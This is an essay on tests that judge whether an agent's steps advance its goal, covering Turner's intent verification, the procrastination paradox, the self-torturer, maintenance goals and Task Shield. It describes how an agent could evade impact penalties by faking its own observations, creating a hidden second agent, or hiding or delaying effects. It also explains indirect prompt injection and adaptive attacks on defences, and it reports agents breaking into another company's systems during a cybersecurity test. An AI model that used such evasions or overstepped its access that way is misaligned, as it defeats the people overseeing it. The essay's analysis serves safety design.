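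Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, accepts a step that worsens the measure by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the designer gradually lowers. At T = 1, the method accepts a one-point loss 37% of the time, and at T = 0.25 only 2% of the time. This suits a program searching through possible solutions in a computer's memory, but an agent using it in a kitchen would accept some harmful steps at random.

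The last remedy is for the agent to record, before any step that doesn't improve the measure, what the step is for, what it should observe if the step works, and when to check. For the blocks, the entry might be "C goes to the table to free A; B will be on C after the next move". Before a step that only gathers information, the agent should list the possible answers and what it would do after each. This rules out checks that couldn't change its choice. Recording the reason in advance also helps in Tetris, where the moves alone don't show whether a player was checking a column or changing plans.

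This remedy allows any useless step for which the agent can give a plausible reason, at least until the review. With a review after five steps and one renewal, the agent can waste ten steps on a bad reason. If it may replace each failed reason with a new one, it can waste any number of steps, so the allowance has to apply to the whole task. A renewal should also require evidence that the agent did not have when it gave the first reason.

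## Blocking actions that do not serve the goal

Sometimes a designer wants a stricter step test, to block steps that do nothing for the agent's goal and only help it get around a restriction. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a rule against such steps, called intent verification. It compares each action with the null action, which is doing nothing for one step. If an action does not leave the agent strictly better able to achieve its own goal than the null action would, the agent gets a penalty large enough to rule the action out.

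### The restriction and how to evade it

Turner's rule was part of a larger proposal for limiting the side effects of an agent whose goal somebody has specified badly. The proposal measures an action's impact by how much it changes what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. For each goal u in a chosen set, let Q_u(a) be the best expected score on u that the agent could still get after action a, and let Q_u(null) be the same after doing nothing. Then

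penalty(a) = Σ w(u) · |Q_u(a) − Q_u(null)|,

where w(u) is the weight of each goal. Breaking things reduces what the agent could achieve, and acquiring money or computing power increases it. The absolute value makes both count as impact. The agent maximises the score on its own goal minus these penalties, after dividing them by an allowance that the designer chooses.

In one of Turner's examples, the agent's goal is a painted floor square. It can knock over a bucket of paint, enter a closet through a one-way door, or do nothing. The penalty is calculated over four goals, each with a weight of 1/4: the square painted, the square unpainted, the agent in the closet, and the agent outside it. Knocking over the bucket puts only "unpainted" out of reach, so the penalty is 1/4. Dividing this by the allowance of 0.5 gives 0.5, for a total score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Entering the closet puts both "painted"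 and "outside" out of reach, for a total of 0 − 1 = −1. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent paints the square and then stops.

Scores on the agent's own goal lie between 0 and 1, so an action with a scaled penalty above 1 always does worse than inaction. Turner uses a penalty of 1.01 to forbid an action.

A capable agent gains by lowering the penalty without lowering its impact. Daniel Demski suggested that the agent could build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it suitable observations. Turner's formal goals score only the agent's actions and observations, so the device can keep every attainable score unchanged while the agent pursues its real goal without limit. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, described a similar trick, in which the agent's first action creates a second agent that pursues the first one's goal on a huge scale but leaves the first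 agent's future observations unchanged. Armstrong calculated that the penalty would be about the same as for an action with no effect.

Other evasions depend on timing or secrecy. The agent could act early to reduce a penalty it expects later, or delay the effects of its actions until after the period the penalty covers. It could also hide what it has done, because people's reactions would add to its measured impact.

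Turner observed that all these schemes seem to include at least one step that does not advance the agent's goal. For example, a device that fakes an agent's observations does not help the agent if its only goal is a painted square.

### Small actions and large ones

The basic version of intent verification accepts an action only if

Q(a) > Q(null),

where Q is the best expected score on the agent's own goal by the end of a fixed period, assuming that the agent acts perfectly from the next step on and ignores the impact penalty. In the discounted mug example, the rule accepts only the trip to the microwave, because placing the cold mug is worth less than waiting. Reading the label on an uncertain heater can also pass, because reading it now is better than reading it one step later.

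This version assumes that actions are small. If a single action can be as large as "go to the shop and buy food", the agent can include an evasion in it, and the whole action may still be better than doing nothing. For large actions, Turner suggested a stricter version, in which the agent may only take the best action for its goal or do nothing. An action that includes building an evasion device wastes resources, so it is not the best one and is blocked. The best action must still pass the ordinary impact test. In effect, the agent follows the best plan until its impact becomes too large.

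Both versions need Q, and computing Q exactly requires a full planner. Turner tested the impact penalty in small grid worlds, where the agent could plan with a simulator, but reported no experiment on intent verification.

### Restraint can look like evasion

Armstrong objected that the rule can't distinguish an agent that holds back from one that cheats. Any plan that achieves less than the maximum must fall short somewhere. Armstrong argued that if such a plan is divided finely enough, some of its steps will lower the expected score, whether the plan is honestly modest or includes a hidden second agent.

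Turner replied that the rule compares each step with doing nothing, not with the best possible step. Making one paperclip is far from the maximum but better than making none. Armstrong answered with an imaginary paperclip machine. The agent orders one paperclip, the machine asks the agent to confirm that it doesn't want more, and the agent confirms. Confirming is a mistake if the goal is to make paperclips.

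Suppose the machine can make up to 100 paperclips, the score is the number made divided by 100, and the machine will wait indefinitely for an answer. An agent that idles for a step can still change the order to 100, so Q(null) = 1. Confirming the order for one paperclip fixes the score at 0.01, so the rule rejects it. Turner's reply works when waiting loses something for good, for example if the machine could make one paperclip per step and every idle step meant one fewer. It doesn't work when holding back means giving up a larger option that waiting would have kept open. Turner acknowledged that it was an open question how far the reply holds, and the two agreed to continue the discussion in private.

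A commenter named Ofer raised a related problem with tasks that take several steps. Suppose a paperclip takes five steps to make. The rule assumes that after the first step the agent will switch to the best unrestricted plan. That plan may start with something useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, and make the unfinished paperclip worthless. The first step is then no better than waiting, so the rule rejects it. Only a step that completes a paperclip is likely to pass.

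Calculating Q for the agent as it will really behave, with the impact penalty in force, would let modest work through. The first of the five steps would pass, because the agent would go on to finish the paperclip. But this change would also let through evasion devices that the original assumption catches, because an agent under a penalty can achieve more once it has escaped the penalty.

Turner considered false rejections the lesser problem, because a designer could loosen the rule once it had stopped the harmful behaviour. Ofer replied that a filter that accepts actions at random also blocks everything harmful at its strictest setting, but loosening it never makes it useful. Turner called this a straw man, and Ofer explained that the example was meant only to show the gap in Turner's argument. I find Ofer's point persuasive.

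Any rule can prevent harm by blocking an action, so a rule is useful only if it blocks harmful actions while letting useful ones through. Turner also suggested letting the agent follow just the first part of the best plan, but Ofer pointed out that the best plan might begin with the dangerous step.

### Waiting until the last moment

Another commenter asked how the agent would behave under the rule if every action had a certain, known result. It would put off its work until the last possible step.

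Suppose the agent has ten steps left to put a hot mug on the table, and needs four. The score is 1 if it finishes in time and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The agent can still score 1 whether it goes to the microwave now or waits a step. Going now is therefore not strictly better than waiting, so it gets the 1.01 penalty. The same comparison blocks the trip until only four steps are left, so the agent waits six times. At that point, waiting would make success impossible, so the trip passes. Each remaining action then passes for the same reason.

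Turner agreed that this would happen in such a world, but expected the situation to be rare. An agent that wrongly believed it could safely wait would start acting once it realised its mistake.

A little uncertainty breaks the tie. Suppose the microwave works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the mug cold, and the agent can try again. With ten steps left, going now leaves time for seven attempts at heating, while waiting leaves time for six. The chance of failure is 0.1⁷ if the agent goes now and 0.1⁶ if it waits, so the trip passes immediately. But the difference is less than one in a million, and an agent that estimates its chances from experience could not detect it.

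The other part of Turner's reply is weaker. If the agent wrongly believes that the microwave always works, it waits six steps and discovers the fault only when the heating fails. By then it has two steps left and needs three. Overall it succeeds 90% of the time, although starting at once would have made success almost certain. A discount on later success would fix this example, since from the start the trip would then be worth more than waiting.

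### What counts as doing nothing

The comparison also depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. Turner assumes the designer specifies the null action in advance. Standing still is harmless for an agent at a table, but for one that is driving a car or pouring boiling water, doing nothing for one step can be the worst choice available, and almost any other action will then pass the comparison.

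The mug task with exactly four steps left has the same weakness. Suppose the table also holds an old heater that takes three steps and shatters the mug half the time. Waiting now makes success impossible, so Q(null) = 0. Going to the microwave gives Q = 1 and using the heater gives Q = 0.5, so both pass. This matters little if the agent always picks the best passing action, as Turner's does, but it matters more when the gate checks actions proposed by a language model, which may propose the heater first. Turner's stricter version would reject the heater, but only because it requires the best action at every step.

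Later versions of the proposal kept the null action and dropped intent verification. In 2020, Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published a version that penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, but doesn't require each step to advance the main one. In another version from that year, Turner penalised the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, to remove its reason for seeking power. This nearly reverses intent verification, which allows the agent to walk to the microwave because doing so improves its position. The later version penalises the step for that same improvement. One reader asked how such an agent could do a task whose reward comes only after several steps of preparation.

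### Task Shield

Language-model agents have a more immediate need for such a test. An agent that reads e-mails and web pages may find instructions that its user never gave, such as a line in an invoice that tells it to send money to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In December 2024, Feiran Jia and colleagues proposed a defence called Task Shield. It checks whether each instruction and each tool call (a command to outside software) contributes to the goals that the user stated, rather than trying to recognise harmful instructions.

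Task Shield uses a language model to extract the instructions from each message, including any text that a tool returns. The model then scores how much each instruction or proposed tool call contributes to the user's goals. If an instruction or call contributes to none of them, Task Shield sends the agent a warning that restates those goals, and the agent can correct its course. Indirect help counts, so opening a file is acceptable if the user's task depends on what the file contains.

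Task Shield relies on a model's judgement of relevance, whereas Turner's rule calculates the value of an action and compares it with doing nothing. Task Shield can therefore be used without a planner, and it avoids the six waits in the mug example, but it could pass a redundant search on the right subject every time.

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the defence reduced the attack success rate from nearly half to 2.07% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from about half to 69.79%. The agent completed more tasks because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often neglects the user's. But the attacks used fixed templates that were not designed to fool Task Shield.

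That limitation mattered for other defences. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Task Shield was not one of the 12, but an attacker could adapt to it in the same way, by wording an instruction as a necessary part of the user's task.

Companies have since built similar checks into their systems. Meta's LlamaFirewall, released in 2025, includes a model that checks whether an agent has departed from the user's objective. Together with a filter for suspicious text, it reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%. In December 2025, Google described a check for its agent in Chrome, in which a separate model can veto any action that doesn't serve the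 user's goal. This model sees a description of the action but not the web page, which makes it harder for text on the page to influence the decision.

### Useful but forbidden

An action can serve the goal and still be forbidden. If the microwave is locked and the key is in a guest's coat, taking the key lowers the true distance to the goal of a hot mug, is better than doing nothing, and contributes to what the user asked for. Every test in this section could accept that action, and a more accurate test would accept it with more confidence.

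Real agents have taken actions that do not serve their assigned goal. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

A designer therefore needs separate rules about how an agent may pursue its goal. Google's browser agent, for example, has to ask the user before it makes a purchase, even if the task requires one. Anthropic took a related approach in March 2026 with an automatic approval mode for Claude Code, its coding agent. A separate model reviews the agent's riskier actions and checks whether the user authorised them, not just whether they would help. The reviewing model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

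The order in which the designer applies the two kinds of rule also matters. Suppose that taking the key from the coat would let the agent finish in six actions, while asking the microwave's owner for permission would take eight. If the progress measure counts every physically possible action, the starting distance is six. A first step towards the owner leaves seven actions by either route, so the step test rejects it for increasing the distance. The rule on means rejects taking the key, so the agent can do neither. If the designer removes the forbidden actions before measuring distance, the starting distance is eight. The step towards the owner then lowers it to seven, and the step test allows it.

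## Setting the test for goals that are distant, endless or vague

Removing the forbidden actions does not help when the agent can always pursue the goal later. As the mug task showed, if there is no deadline, a test that only forbids lowering the chance of success lets the agent wait forever. Long projects are also hard to judge when no single step makes a noticeable difference to the outcome, or when the goal has no finishing point from which to measure.

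### An agent that trusts its later self

Careful reasoning does not prevent endless delay. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose only goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. Doing nothing leaves its program unchanged, so it faces the same choice at the next step. It may do nothing only if it can prove that it will press the button later. It reasons as follows:

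1. If the agent waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or wait again.
2. If it waits again, it must have found a proof that it will press the button at some later step.
3. Whatever the agent proves is true, so in that case it will press the button later.
4. Either way the agent presses the button eventually, so it may wait now.

The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button, a problem known as the procrastination paradox.

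Line 3 is the weak point. A result by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. The agent could try to avoid this by using a different proof system at each step, each able to prove that everything the next one proves is true. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that this fails if the series is endless, because none of the systems can be true of the ordinary counting numbers. A system in the series may be consistent, but it fits only "nonstandard" numbers, which include extra elements larger than anything counting can reach. Such a system can prove that the agent presses the button at some step, although counting never reaches that step.

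The button example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose each agent in an endless line has its own system and waits whenever it can prove that a later agent will press the button. By the reasoning above, every agent finds such a proof and waits, so no agent presses the button and every agent has proved something false.

The argument has an inductive step but no base case, because each agent's reason for waiting depends on a later agent and there is no last agent. Fallenstein and Soares note that a system that used probabilities instead of formal proofs ran into almost the same paradox.

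An agent that doesn't trust its later proofs can't complete line 3, so it presses the button immediately. But it also can't approve an obviously safe change to its own program if the changed program would rely on the same proof system.

### Restoring a base case

The simplest fix is a deadline. If the tenth step is the last chance to press, the agent can't rely on a later step, so it presses then. It can still waste the nine earlier steps, as it did under intent verification.

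The designer can also limit delay with a ranking function, in this case a count that falls with each postponement. Fallenstein and Soares discuss a finite series of proof systems, numbered from 7 down to 0, in which each system can prove that the one below it is sound. Each postponement uses up one level. At level 0 the agent has no lower system to trust, so it presses the button after at most seven postponements. The designer of a step test wants such a limit, but Fallenstein and Soares find it unsatisfactory for an agent that improves itself, because the agent could justify only seven changes to its program.

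A language-model agent might need such a count when it can pass a task to a copy of itself. Each handover is easy to justify because the copy is just as capable, but the copy can use the same justification to pass the task on again. The handovers will end if the count falls with each one and the agent that has the task when the count reaches zero must do the work.

A discount also works. If pressing the button after t steps is worth 0.9^t, pressing now is worth 1 and pressing later is worth at most 0.9, so a proof that the agent will eventually press it is no longer enough to justify waiting.

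Discounting also lets an agent justify any number of changes to its program, even if each version can trust the next only on certain claims. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) constructs an endless series of proof systems that prove only true things. Each can prove that the next is reliable for claims of the form "for every time t, this holds up to t", provided that a computer can check the claim for any particular t. "The agent never destroys the world" has this form, but "the agent presses the button at some time" does not. A comparison between two discounted totals can be put in this form, because the distant future can change a discounted total only slightly. With a discount of 0.9 per step, everything from the fiftieth step onward carries about 0.5% of the total weight.

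### When waiting always pays more

In the button problem, pressing immediately is at least as good as pressing later. Other problems have no best time to act. Suppose the agent earns t points if it presses the button after t steps. Waiting one more step and then pressing always earns one more point than pressing now, so every wait passes a test that compares the two. But an agent that always waits never presses the button and earns nothing.

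Capping the prize doesn't fix this. If pressing after t steps earns 1 − (1/2)^t, the prize stays below 1, but each extra step of waiting still raises it. Penalizing delay may not help either. If the agent loses 0.1 points for each step it waits and the prize rises by 1, every wait passes the test while the agent's losses grow forever.

A discount creates a best time to take a growing prize only if it eventually outweighs the growth. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a prize of t points after t steps has its highest discounted value, about 3.49 points, at steps nine and ten. If the prize grows by 20% per step, its discounted value rises by 8% per step, and the agent waits forever.

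The designer therefore has to settle for a result that is good enough. This is easy with the limited prize, because after seven steps the agent is within 1% of the most it could earn. With an unlimited prize, no result is close to the best, so the designer has to pick a stopping date for some other reason, such as when somebody needs the result, and accept that a later date would have scored higher.

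A random stopping rule can give an agent an infinite expected prize even though it will usually win little. Suppose stopping at time t wins t points, and the agent flips a fair coin at times 2, 4, 8 and so on, stopping at the first heads. It will almost certainly stop eventually, and its expected prize is 2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + …, which is infinite. But three times out of four it wins no more than 4 points.

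Judging steps by expected value can also lead an agent to certain ruin. Suppose an agent starts with one point and may flip a fair coin as often as it likes. Heads triples its points, and tails loses them all and ends the game. Flipping once more and then stopping always raises the expected total by half, so every flip passes the test. After ten flips the expected total is about 58 points, but the chance that the agent has any points left is 1 in 1,024. An agent that never stops flipping is certain to lose everything.

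### The self-torturer

In the second kind of failure, each step does seem to be an improvement. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a person wearing a device that sends an electric current through the body, with a dial that goes from 0 to 1,000. Each week the person may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but may never turn it down. Adjacent settings feel the same. The highest setting is so painful that the person would gladly give back all $10 million to be at 0 again.

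A step test that compares each setting with the next accepts all 1,000 turns, since each brings money and no noticeable increase in pain. Yet the person prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. These preferences form a cycle, which would normally suggest a mistake, but each seems reasonable by itself.

One response is that the differences are real and the person could measure them. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest having the person try the settings many times in varying order and describe the pain each time. They might call one setting "moderately painful" in 3.7% of trials and the next in 4%. This works in principle, but it would take more than 30,000 trials at each setting for a difference that small to exceed twice its standard error. An agent that judges its own progress has the same problem whenever the effect of a step is much smaller than the error in its measurement.

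### Judging a stretch of activity

Tenenbaum and Raffman argued in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012) that the mistake need not lie in any particular turn of the dial. They call a project vague if it has no exact point of completion and needs many actions of some kind, but no particular one of them. Writing a book, for example, takes many hours, but the author could skip any one of them and still finish. On many afternoons the author would rather read the newspaper, and one more article would do no harm. But an author who always chose the newspaper for that reason would never finish the book.

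If there are seven shops on the way home, a shopper who needs milk can pass the first six but then has to stop at the seventh. A step test can handle this goal because a particular step eventually becomes necessary, which never happens with the book.

Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore judge a vague project over the whole period in which the agent pursues it, and require the agent to do enough in that time. At any given moment, the agent is permitted, but not required, to work on the project even if something else would be slightly better right then. If it never does so, its conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single choice was. The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living without much pain, and must stop at a point that is acceptable for both.

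This explains why the same turn of the dial can be reasonable as a one-time offer but contribute to disaster as one of a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets each previous turn and expects no more offers. That person seems rational even at the highest setting. A gate that receives only the current state and the proposed action also lacks information about the rest of the series, so it can't detect that a small concession is the nine-hundredth, however accurately it evaluates single steps.

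Risk should also be counted across the whole project. Suppose a shortcut has a 0.1% chance of ruining a project. A test that allows up to 0.1% risk per step will accept it every time, and after 1,000 shortcuts the chance of ruin is 63%. A limit of 5% for the whole project would allow only 51 of them.

### Is there really no wrong step?

Other philosophers think that some particular turn of the dial must be a mistake. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, treats the puzzle as a version of the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing nearly all of them does. Most theories of vagueness imply that the claim about one grain is false somewhere, even if nobody can say where.

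Elson illustrates this with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall in ten hours. If a cairn needs exactly 15 stones and each takes half an hour to move, an ordinary comparison of the options shows that the shepherd can rest for two and a half hours and must then start. If "cairn" is vague, no single stone seems to matter, so the shepherd can always justify resting for another half hour. Elson thinks this reasoning is wrong at some stone.

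Elson treats the self-torturer similarly. In his model, each setting adds 5 units of benefit from money, while the harm from pain grows by about a third per setting. Net benefit is highest at setting 10, so the next turn is a mistake. Real preferences are less exact, so the peak is a range of settings, and Elson suggests picking any setting in it. Even then, not every turn is an improvement. His model assumes that each increase in pain is slight but noticeable, and he admits that unnoticeable increases remain a problem for every account.

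*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that such goals are graded, not vague. An author doesn't aim for a book that is vaguely good enough, since a better book is always preferable. If the harms and benefits of the turns simply add up, and all 1,000 together do more harm than good, at least one turn must do more harm than good. Portmore takes a middle position in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, granting that each turn may be better than stopping but arguing that the person can still be wrong to take it.

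Elson's view implies that a sufficiently precise step test would stop the self-torturer in time, while Tenenbaum and Raffman's implies that no test of single steps could. The designer seldom has a measure precise enough for this difference to matter, and needs a rule for stopping whoever is right.

The usual rule is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be irrational about planning to stop at setting 25 and stopping at 26 instead, if 26 is also acceptable. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that breaking a plan can't be the mistake when somebody never made one and ends up at 1,000. He also thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman's permission is too loose. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant leaks radiation while someone is writing an article. Working is a means to the article, but the writer could leave and finish it at home. White thinks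 Tenenbaum and Raffman say too little about why their permission doesn't cover staying.

White's own rule is to take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not anyone made that plan. To find such a plan, he borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The person compares only widely spaced settings, such as 0, 50 and 100. If 300 is better than every lower setting in this series, but 350 is clearly worse than one of them, the plan should end at 300. The rule applies only if the person could have foreseen the later choices and nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly.

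An agent can use this rule because it replaces a comparison too fine for the agent to make with a coarser one that it can make. The rule also keeps the point of comparison fixed. On White's account, the self-torturer errs by comparing each setting only with the one just before it, so the baseline gets worse as the pain increases.

### Goals with no finish

Some goals require the agent to keep a condition true, such as keeping a battery charged or a website working. Researchers who study software agents call these maintenance goals, as opposed to achievement goals, which can be completed. Measuring the distance to a maintenance goal is of little use, because the distance is zero from the start and stays zero until something goes wrong.

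*Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (2021) rejects the obvious definition of success, that the condition always holds, because it doesn't allow for a condition that lapses and then returns, as when a lawn grows too long and somebody mows it. The definition also makes a step test useless after a lapse, because the condition can no longer always hold, so repairing the damage brings the agent no closer to success than ignoring it.

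Agents can respond to a lapse after it happens or act on a prediction that one is coming. Suppose a rover starts at its charger with 100 units of charge and has to keep at least 20. Each metre it drives uses one unit. A test that checks only the charge lets it drive 80 metres away. A better measure subtracts what recovery would take:

margin = current charge − required charge − charge needed to return.

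After x metres, the margin is (100 − x) − 20 − x = 80 − 2x. It reaches zero at 40 metres, where the rover has to turn back. If it turns back at 45 metres, it arrives with 10 units, a lapse it can repair by recharging. Beyond 50 metres it can't get back, although its charge at that point is still well above the required 20.

Once the condition has lapsed, restoring it is a goal with an end point, so the earlier measures apply. The designer can require that the remaining recovery work keep decreasing and that recovery finish within a set time.

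An audit of the whole period should record the share of time the condition held, how often it lapsed and how long each lapse lasted. A freezer that stays cold for 99% of 1,000 hours may have warmed up for one hour on ten occasions, which may do little harm, or for ten hours at once, which can spoil the food.

An agent with several goals also needs to compare progress on maintenance goals with progress on its other goals. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith) defines partial completion of a maintenance goal by how relevant the goal still is, and outlines how the agent can update this estimate as it works. A later paper, *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022), puts estimates for both kinds of goal into one framework and illustrates it with an autonomous rover.

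Open-ended research has neither a final state nor a condition to maintain. Another experiment could always improve the result, so this kind of research resembles the prize that grows with waiting. The designer can set a finite goal for each stretch of work, such as confirming or ruling out at least one of five named battery materials within two weeks. Ruling one out counts because it changes what the agent should do next. The agent has to name the materials beforehand, or it could present whatever it did as the intended result.

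### Every step passes and the project fails

Suppose an agent has 100 hours to produce a survey of a research field. In each hour it can either read another paper or write. If it stops reading with 80 or more hours left, it is certain to write an acceptable survey. With 20 hours or fewer left, it is certain to fail. In between, its chance of success is

(hours left − 20) / 60.

Each extra hour of reading in this middle range lowers the chance by 1.67 percentage points. The step test allows a drop of up to 2 points per hour so that it doesn't block useful reading, which means every hour of reading passes. The agent reads for 100 hours and writes nothing, though no single hour takes the project from safe to hopeless.

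The table shows how other rules would work. Under each one, the agent reads until the rule stops it and then writes for the remaining time.

| Rule | Hours of reading | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 points lost per hour | 100 | 0% |
| Review every 3 hours, at most 5 points lost since the last review | 100 | 0% |
| Review every 20 hours, at most 5 points lost since the start | 40 | 67% |
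| Review every 10 hours, at most 5 points lost since the start | 30 | 83% |
| Reading budget of 20 hours, set at the start | 20 | 100% |

The second rule fails although it judges whole intervals. Three hours of reading take away exactly 5 points, so each interval passes, and the next review starts from the lower level. This is the self-torturer's mistake with larger steps. The third and fourth rules compare with the start, so they count all the losses so far, but each catches the problem only at its next review. The budget does best because it stops the reading before any loss occurs. But it depends on a good estimate, and a budget of 30 hours would give the same 83% as the fourth rule.

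Adding up the hourly losses is not a reliable substitute. If the agent can't detect a change of less than 6 points, it will record a loss of zero for every hour, so the sum will also be zero. If it compares its position with the start instead, it will notice the loss after 24 hours of reading, when its chance of success is still 93%.

### A procedure for long projects

These repairs can be combined into one procedure:

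1. Before the work starts, write down what result would be good enough and when the project ends. For a maintenance goal, write down the condition, the margin to keep and the longest acceptable lapse.
2. Divide the project into stretches, each ending at a checkpoint with a result that somebody can observe.
3. Give each stretch a budget of time, money and risk. Set one limit on postponements for the whole project, so that a new stretch doesn't renew it.
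4. Within a stretch, accept steps that show no gain of their own, but block any step that is forbidden, exceeds the budget or would make the goal unreachable.
5. At each checkpoint, compare the current position with the start and with every earlier checkpoint, not just the last one.
6. If the position is worse than at an earlier checkpoint, or the promised result is missing, change the approach or stop. Revise the limits only if something has happened that nobody could have foreseen.

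Under the fourth rule, the agent doesn't have to justify individual hours of writing or detours, which is the freedom Tenenbaum and Raffman allow. The budgets and checkpoints enforce the requirement to do enough over the whole period.

Each stretch has to be long enough for real progress to show. Suppose a measure rises by r points per hour when work goes well, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two independent readings then has a standard deviation of σ√2. For the expected progress to be at least twice that, the stretch must last at least

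2√2 · σ / r hours.

With r = 1 and σ = 5, that is just over 14 hours. If reviews came every 10 hours, steady work would often look like no work, even though reviews at that interval protected the survey better than reviews every 20 hours. A designer who needs to catch problems sooner than the measure allows has to find a more precise measure or set a tighter budget.

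## Telling short-sighted behaviour from wandering

When a checkpoint shows no progress, the designer needs to know why before changing the step test. The agent may be myopic, choosing steps for their short-term effects and ignoring what follows, or it may be wandering, acting without getting closer to the goal over time. A strict test with short lookahead makes an agent myopic because it rejects every step whose benefit comes later, while a loose test lets an agent wander because almost any step passes. The two failures therefore need opposite changes, and a designer who mistakes one for the other will make the problem worse.

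### Three traces of the mug task

The table shows three runs of the mug task. Each list starts with the value before the first action, and the last column counts trips between the mug and the table.

| Behaviour | True distance | Conditions met | Mug's distance from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound detour: microwave, heat, return, place | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Myopic: place the cold mug, then stop | 4, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
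| Wandering: microwave, table, microwave | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

In the myopic run, the count of conditions met and the true distance to the goal rise at the same step, and then nothing changes. A test that requires a higher count at every step produces this run. In the wandering run, each return trip undoes the progress the agent made on the trip out. A test that accepts any step from which the agent can still reach the goal would let this continue forever.

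The sound detour takes the mug away from its destination, so the crude measure in the last column gets worse even though the true distance falls at every step. After one step, the sound run and the wandering run look the same. They look different only once the wandering agent turns back. A single reversal could also be a corrected mistake, so an auditor should look for repeated reversals.

When nobody can compute the true distance to the goal, an auditor has to rely on weaker signs. If an agent makes early progress on a visible part of the goal, then stops or undoes that progress, this suggests short-sightedness. Revisiting states or repeating commands without gaining new information suggests wandering.

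### Step-by-step reasoning as greedy choice

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model that reasons step by step behaves like a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the best immediate score. They tested this on questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of linked facts, for example from a film to its director. Each question came with part of the network that was certain to contain a route to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

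The researchers identified traps, which are first moves that score best locally but lead to worse results later. They compared four ways of choosing moves:

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best immediate score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

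FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates several sequences of moves, has a language model score each sequence as a whole, and credits the results to the first move. The agent then makes only that move and plans again. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct move, and all failed when forced to start with a trap. This is good evidence that the first move caused most of the difference between the methods.

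Beam search keeps several partial routes open, but it ranks them by the scores collected so far. Suppose it keeps ten routes and the agent faces eleven doors. If the only door that leads to the goal has the lowest immediate score, beam search drops that route before looking behind the door. The same can happen with any fixed number of routes, and Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit.

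However, the proof assumes nothing about how good the immediate score is. If the score were the reduction in true distance to the goal, the greedy choice would always be right. The proof therefore shows the danger of acting greedily on a poor measure, the same danger that the cold mug showed for counting conditions. A model can also consider later consequences while it reasons about the next step. In the simulated household ALFWorld, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting solved 77.4% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for an agent with FLARE and 61.3% for one with an ordinary prompt to alternate reasoning and action. Training can apparently supply much of the foresight that FLARE gets from explicit search.

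With FLARE, the remaining failures were mostly of a different kind. The agent went in loops or stopped before reaching an answer.

### Searching without a system

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines a search that does not wander as one that makes only possible moves, reaches a goal, and visits only necessary states. A state is necessary if cutting any stretch that contains it from the record of visited states would make the record impossible or remove a goal or an exhausted state (one that leads to nothing unexplored). A wrong branch can therefore be useful if the agent rules it out. The record "table, microwave, table, microwave" fails because cutting the middle two entries leaves a possible record and removes no goal or exhausted state.

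They also explain why wandering can go unnoticed in easy tasks. Suppose an agent has to make d decisions in a row, the task has m solutions, and at each decision the agent explores the branch it needs with probability q. They give its chance of finding a solution as

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, the chance is above 99.9% at a depth of 5, but falls to 77% at a depth of 20 and 15% at 40. The formula treats the solutions as independent, although routes in a tree share their early branches, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. A wandering agent could therefore get a nearly perfect score on an evaluation of short tasks.

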